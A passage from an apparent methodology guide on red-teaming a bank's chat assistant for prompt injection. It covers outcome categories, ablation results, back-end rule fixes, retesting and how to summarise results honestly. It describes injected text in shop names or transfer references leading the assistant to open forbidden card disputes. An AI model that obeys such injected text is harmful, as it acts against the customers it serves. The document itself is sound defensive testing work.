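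The table has no row for the rewriter off and the classifier on. If the classifier ran in shadow mode during the third setting, the team can add it from the logs. Suppose the core model followed 30 of the 100 payloads that the classifier would have passed. With the classifier on, the rewriter then reduces the number followed from 30 to 8, which is a good reason to keep the rewriter.

The last row shows what to repair first. The back-end service accepted a quarter of the 100 forbidden calls, and in each of the other rows about a quarter of the attacks that the core model followed were completed (2 of 8, 25 of 100 and 88 of 350). The forbidden calls were of four kinds, with 25 of each. The service denied every request for another customer's transactions, every dispute on a stranger's card and every dispute above the limit. It accepted all 25 disputes over payments that the shop had already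 refunded. The bank forbids these disputes, but the rule exists only in the core model's system prompt, where injection can defeat it.

The bank should add that rule to the back-end service first. This takes a small change to ordinary code and works with the filters on or off. If the ledger shows that all the completed attacks were disputes of this kind, the last column should fall to zero in every row. A better classifier would improve only the first row, and replacing the core model would take much longer and probably still let some attacks succeed.

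The 25% depends on the mix of calls the team chose, so it means little. If half of the calls had concerned refunded payments, the service would have accepted 50%. For a stage with fixed rules, a list of the kinds of call it accepts is more useful than a rate with an interval.

After the repair, the team should repeat the direct calls and also send legitimate disputes, including some over partly refunded payments. The new rule doesn't help if a shop's name makes the assistant open a permitted dispute the customer never asked for. A confirmation screen outside the chat might prevent that. OWASP suggests testing such approval steps for fatigue and false urgency, since people who see many confirmations may stop reading them.

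### Five outcomes

The report should assign one of five outcomes to every run. The table gives the bank's results for the full stack before the repair.

| Outcome | Evidence | Runs | Share, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked upstream | The payload did not reach the core model with its instruction intact | 960 | 96% (94.6–97.0%) |
| Refused by the core model | The payload arrived intact, and the model refused or ignored it | 32 | 3.2% (2.3–4.5%) |
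| Followed but contained | The model obeyed, and a later stage stopped the effect | 6 | 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) |
| Completed | The forbidden effect occurred | 2 | 0.2% (0.06–0.7%) |
| Inconclusive | A timeout, a missing log entry or an unclear result | 0 | – |

All five shares use the 1,000 submitted payloads as the denominator. The core model's own rate uses only the 40 payloads that reached it, so the report should print "8 of 40" beside the percentage. The report should also give a count for each stage, because "blocked upstream" combines 900 payloads stopped by the intent classifier with 60 neutralised by the rewriter, and different teams may run the two stages.

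If the team runs each payload several times, it should report the runs and the worst outcome for each payload. A payload that fails four times and then opens a forbidden dispute is a successful attack that worked in one of five runs. Answers from a fallback model count in the end-to-end results if customers would have received them, but not in the core model's denominator.

Most real tests have some inconclusive runs, and counting them as failed attacks makes the product look safer. Suppose 30 of the 960 blocked runs had no log entries after the classifier, and the test ledger was offline at the time, so nobody could tell whether those attacks succeeded. The end-to-end rate could then be anywhere from 0.2%, if all 30 failed, to 3.2%, if all 30 succeeded. That range doesn't yet allow for chance, and it is wide enough to justify repeating the 30 runs.

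### Untested paths and hidden weaknesses

The report should list each untested path as a finding with an owner and a date, because it would probably get neither in a footnote about scope. For example, a finding could read, "The team did not test references on incoming transfers. Anyone who can send a customer money can write one, and its text bypasses the intent classifier and the query rewriter."

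Some weaknesses are harmless today only because another stage stops the attack. The team should first rate the harm as if the payload had arrived and worked. OWASP's factors for agents include how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond the session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The report should then name the protecting stage separately from the harm rating and state what kind of protection it provides.

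At the bank, the core model's requests for other customers' transactions would do severe harm if they succeeded, but a fixed rule in the back-end service denies them. The bank can reasonably leave this weakness open as long as nobody changes the rule without retesting. The disputes over refunded payments deserved attention sooner because, although each did less harm, before the repair only the two upstream stages and the core model's own resistance could stop them.

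A component that blocks an attack should lower a finding's priority only if somebody is responsible for it as a security control and would notice if it failed. The intent classifier therefore shouldn't lower the priority until the product team agrees to test attacks before changing the threshold. The priority also shouldn't drop much because an attack takes extra effort. OWASP says that robustness against reworded attacks mainly deters casual users, and that systems should withstand determined attackers where the harm is severe.

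### When to test again

OWASP advises retesting after fixes, and a chained application also needs new tests after changes made for reasons other than security. Most changes require only part of the procedure.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Classifier retrained, or its threshold or list of intents changed | Saved payloads and harmless requests through the classifier, then newly admitted payloads through the full stack |
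| Rewriter's model or prompt changed | Rewriter alone, then the full stack |
| Core model, system prompt or provider's filter changed | Direct test and full stack |
| Tool or permission added, or back-end rule changed | Forbidden and legitimate calls to the back-end service, then payloads that aim at the affected tool |
| New entrance | Marked controls and payloads through that entrance |
| None, but several months have passed | Full stack with newly collected payloads |

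Providers can change a model or filter without telling the bank. Running a small set of saved payloads and controls on the staging copy every night may reveal such a change sooner than a scheduled test would.

Barach built such a check into the software for his CV screener. His benchmark runs on every code change, and the build fails unless the defence reduces successful attacks by at least a set fraction, 95% in his example. At the bank, a check like this could miss a weaker core model. The upstream stages reduce completed attacks by about 98%, from 8.8% to 0.2%. If an update made the model follow twice as many payloads, the rates would rise to about 17.6% and 0.4%, but the reduction would still be 98%. The bank should therefore set separate limits for the reach rate, the direct success rate and the number of forbidden calls that the back end accepts.

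### What the summary may claim

A tester with only black-box access can't assign most of the five outcomes. The replies may reveal some completed attacks, for example if the assistant quotes a reference number for a forbidden dispute. Every other attempt is either "no visible success" or inconclusive. A canned reply that arrives unusually fast suggests that an early stage rejected the message, but a cache or a lightly loaded server could also explain the speed.

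Such a tester can still make a useful claim about the product. If none of 1,000 payloads had visibly succeeded, the tester could write: "In the first week of October, none of 1,000 payloads typed into the chat window produced a forbidden effect visible in the replies. The test does not show whether the core model received them." The bank could strengthen this claim by checking its dispute records for the test accounts. But without logs, the tester should not make any claim about the core model or cite its apparent robustness as a reason to remove a filter.

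With the logs and the ablation, the bank's own team can report much more, but it can also mislead readers more easily. Suppose it summarized the first test as "The AI model resisted 99.8% of 1,000 prompt injection attacks." That percentage is correct for the product, but the core model received only 40 of those attacks intact and followed 8 of them.

An accurate summary would read: "With all filters on, 2 of 1,000 payloads typed into the chat window led to a forbidden dispute (0.2%, 95% interval 0.06–0.7%). Upstream stages stopped 960 payloads. The core model followed 8 of the 40 it received, and 350 of 1,000 when the team bypassed those stages. The back-end service accepts disputes over refunded payments and needs a new rule. The team did not test payloads in the references on incoming transfers."
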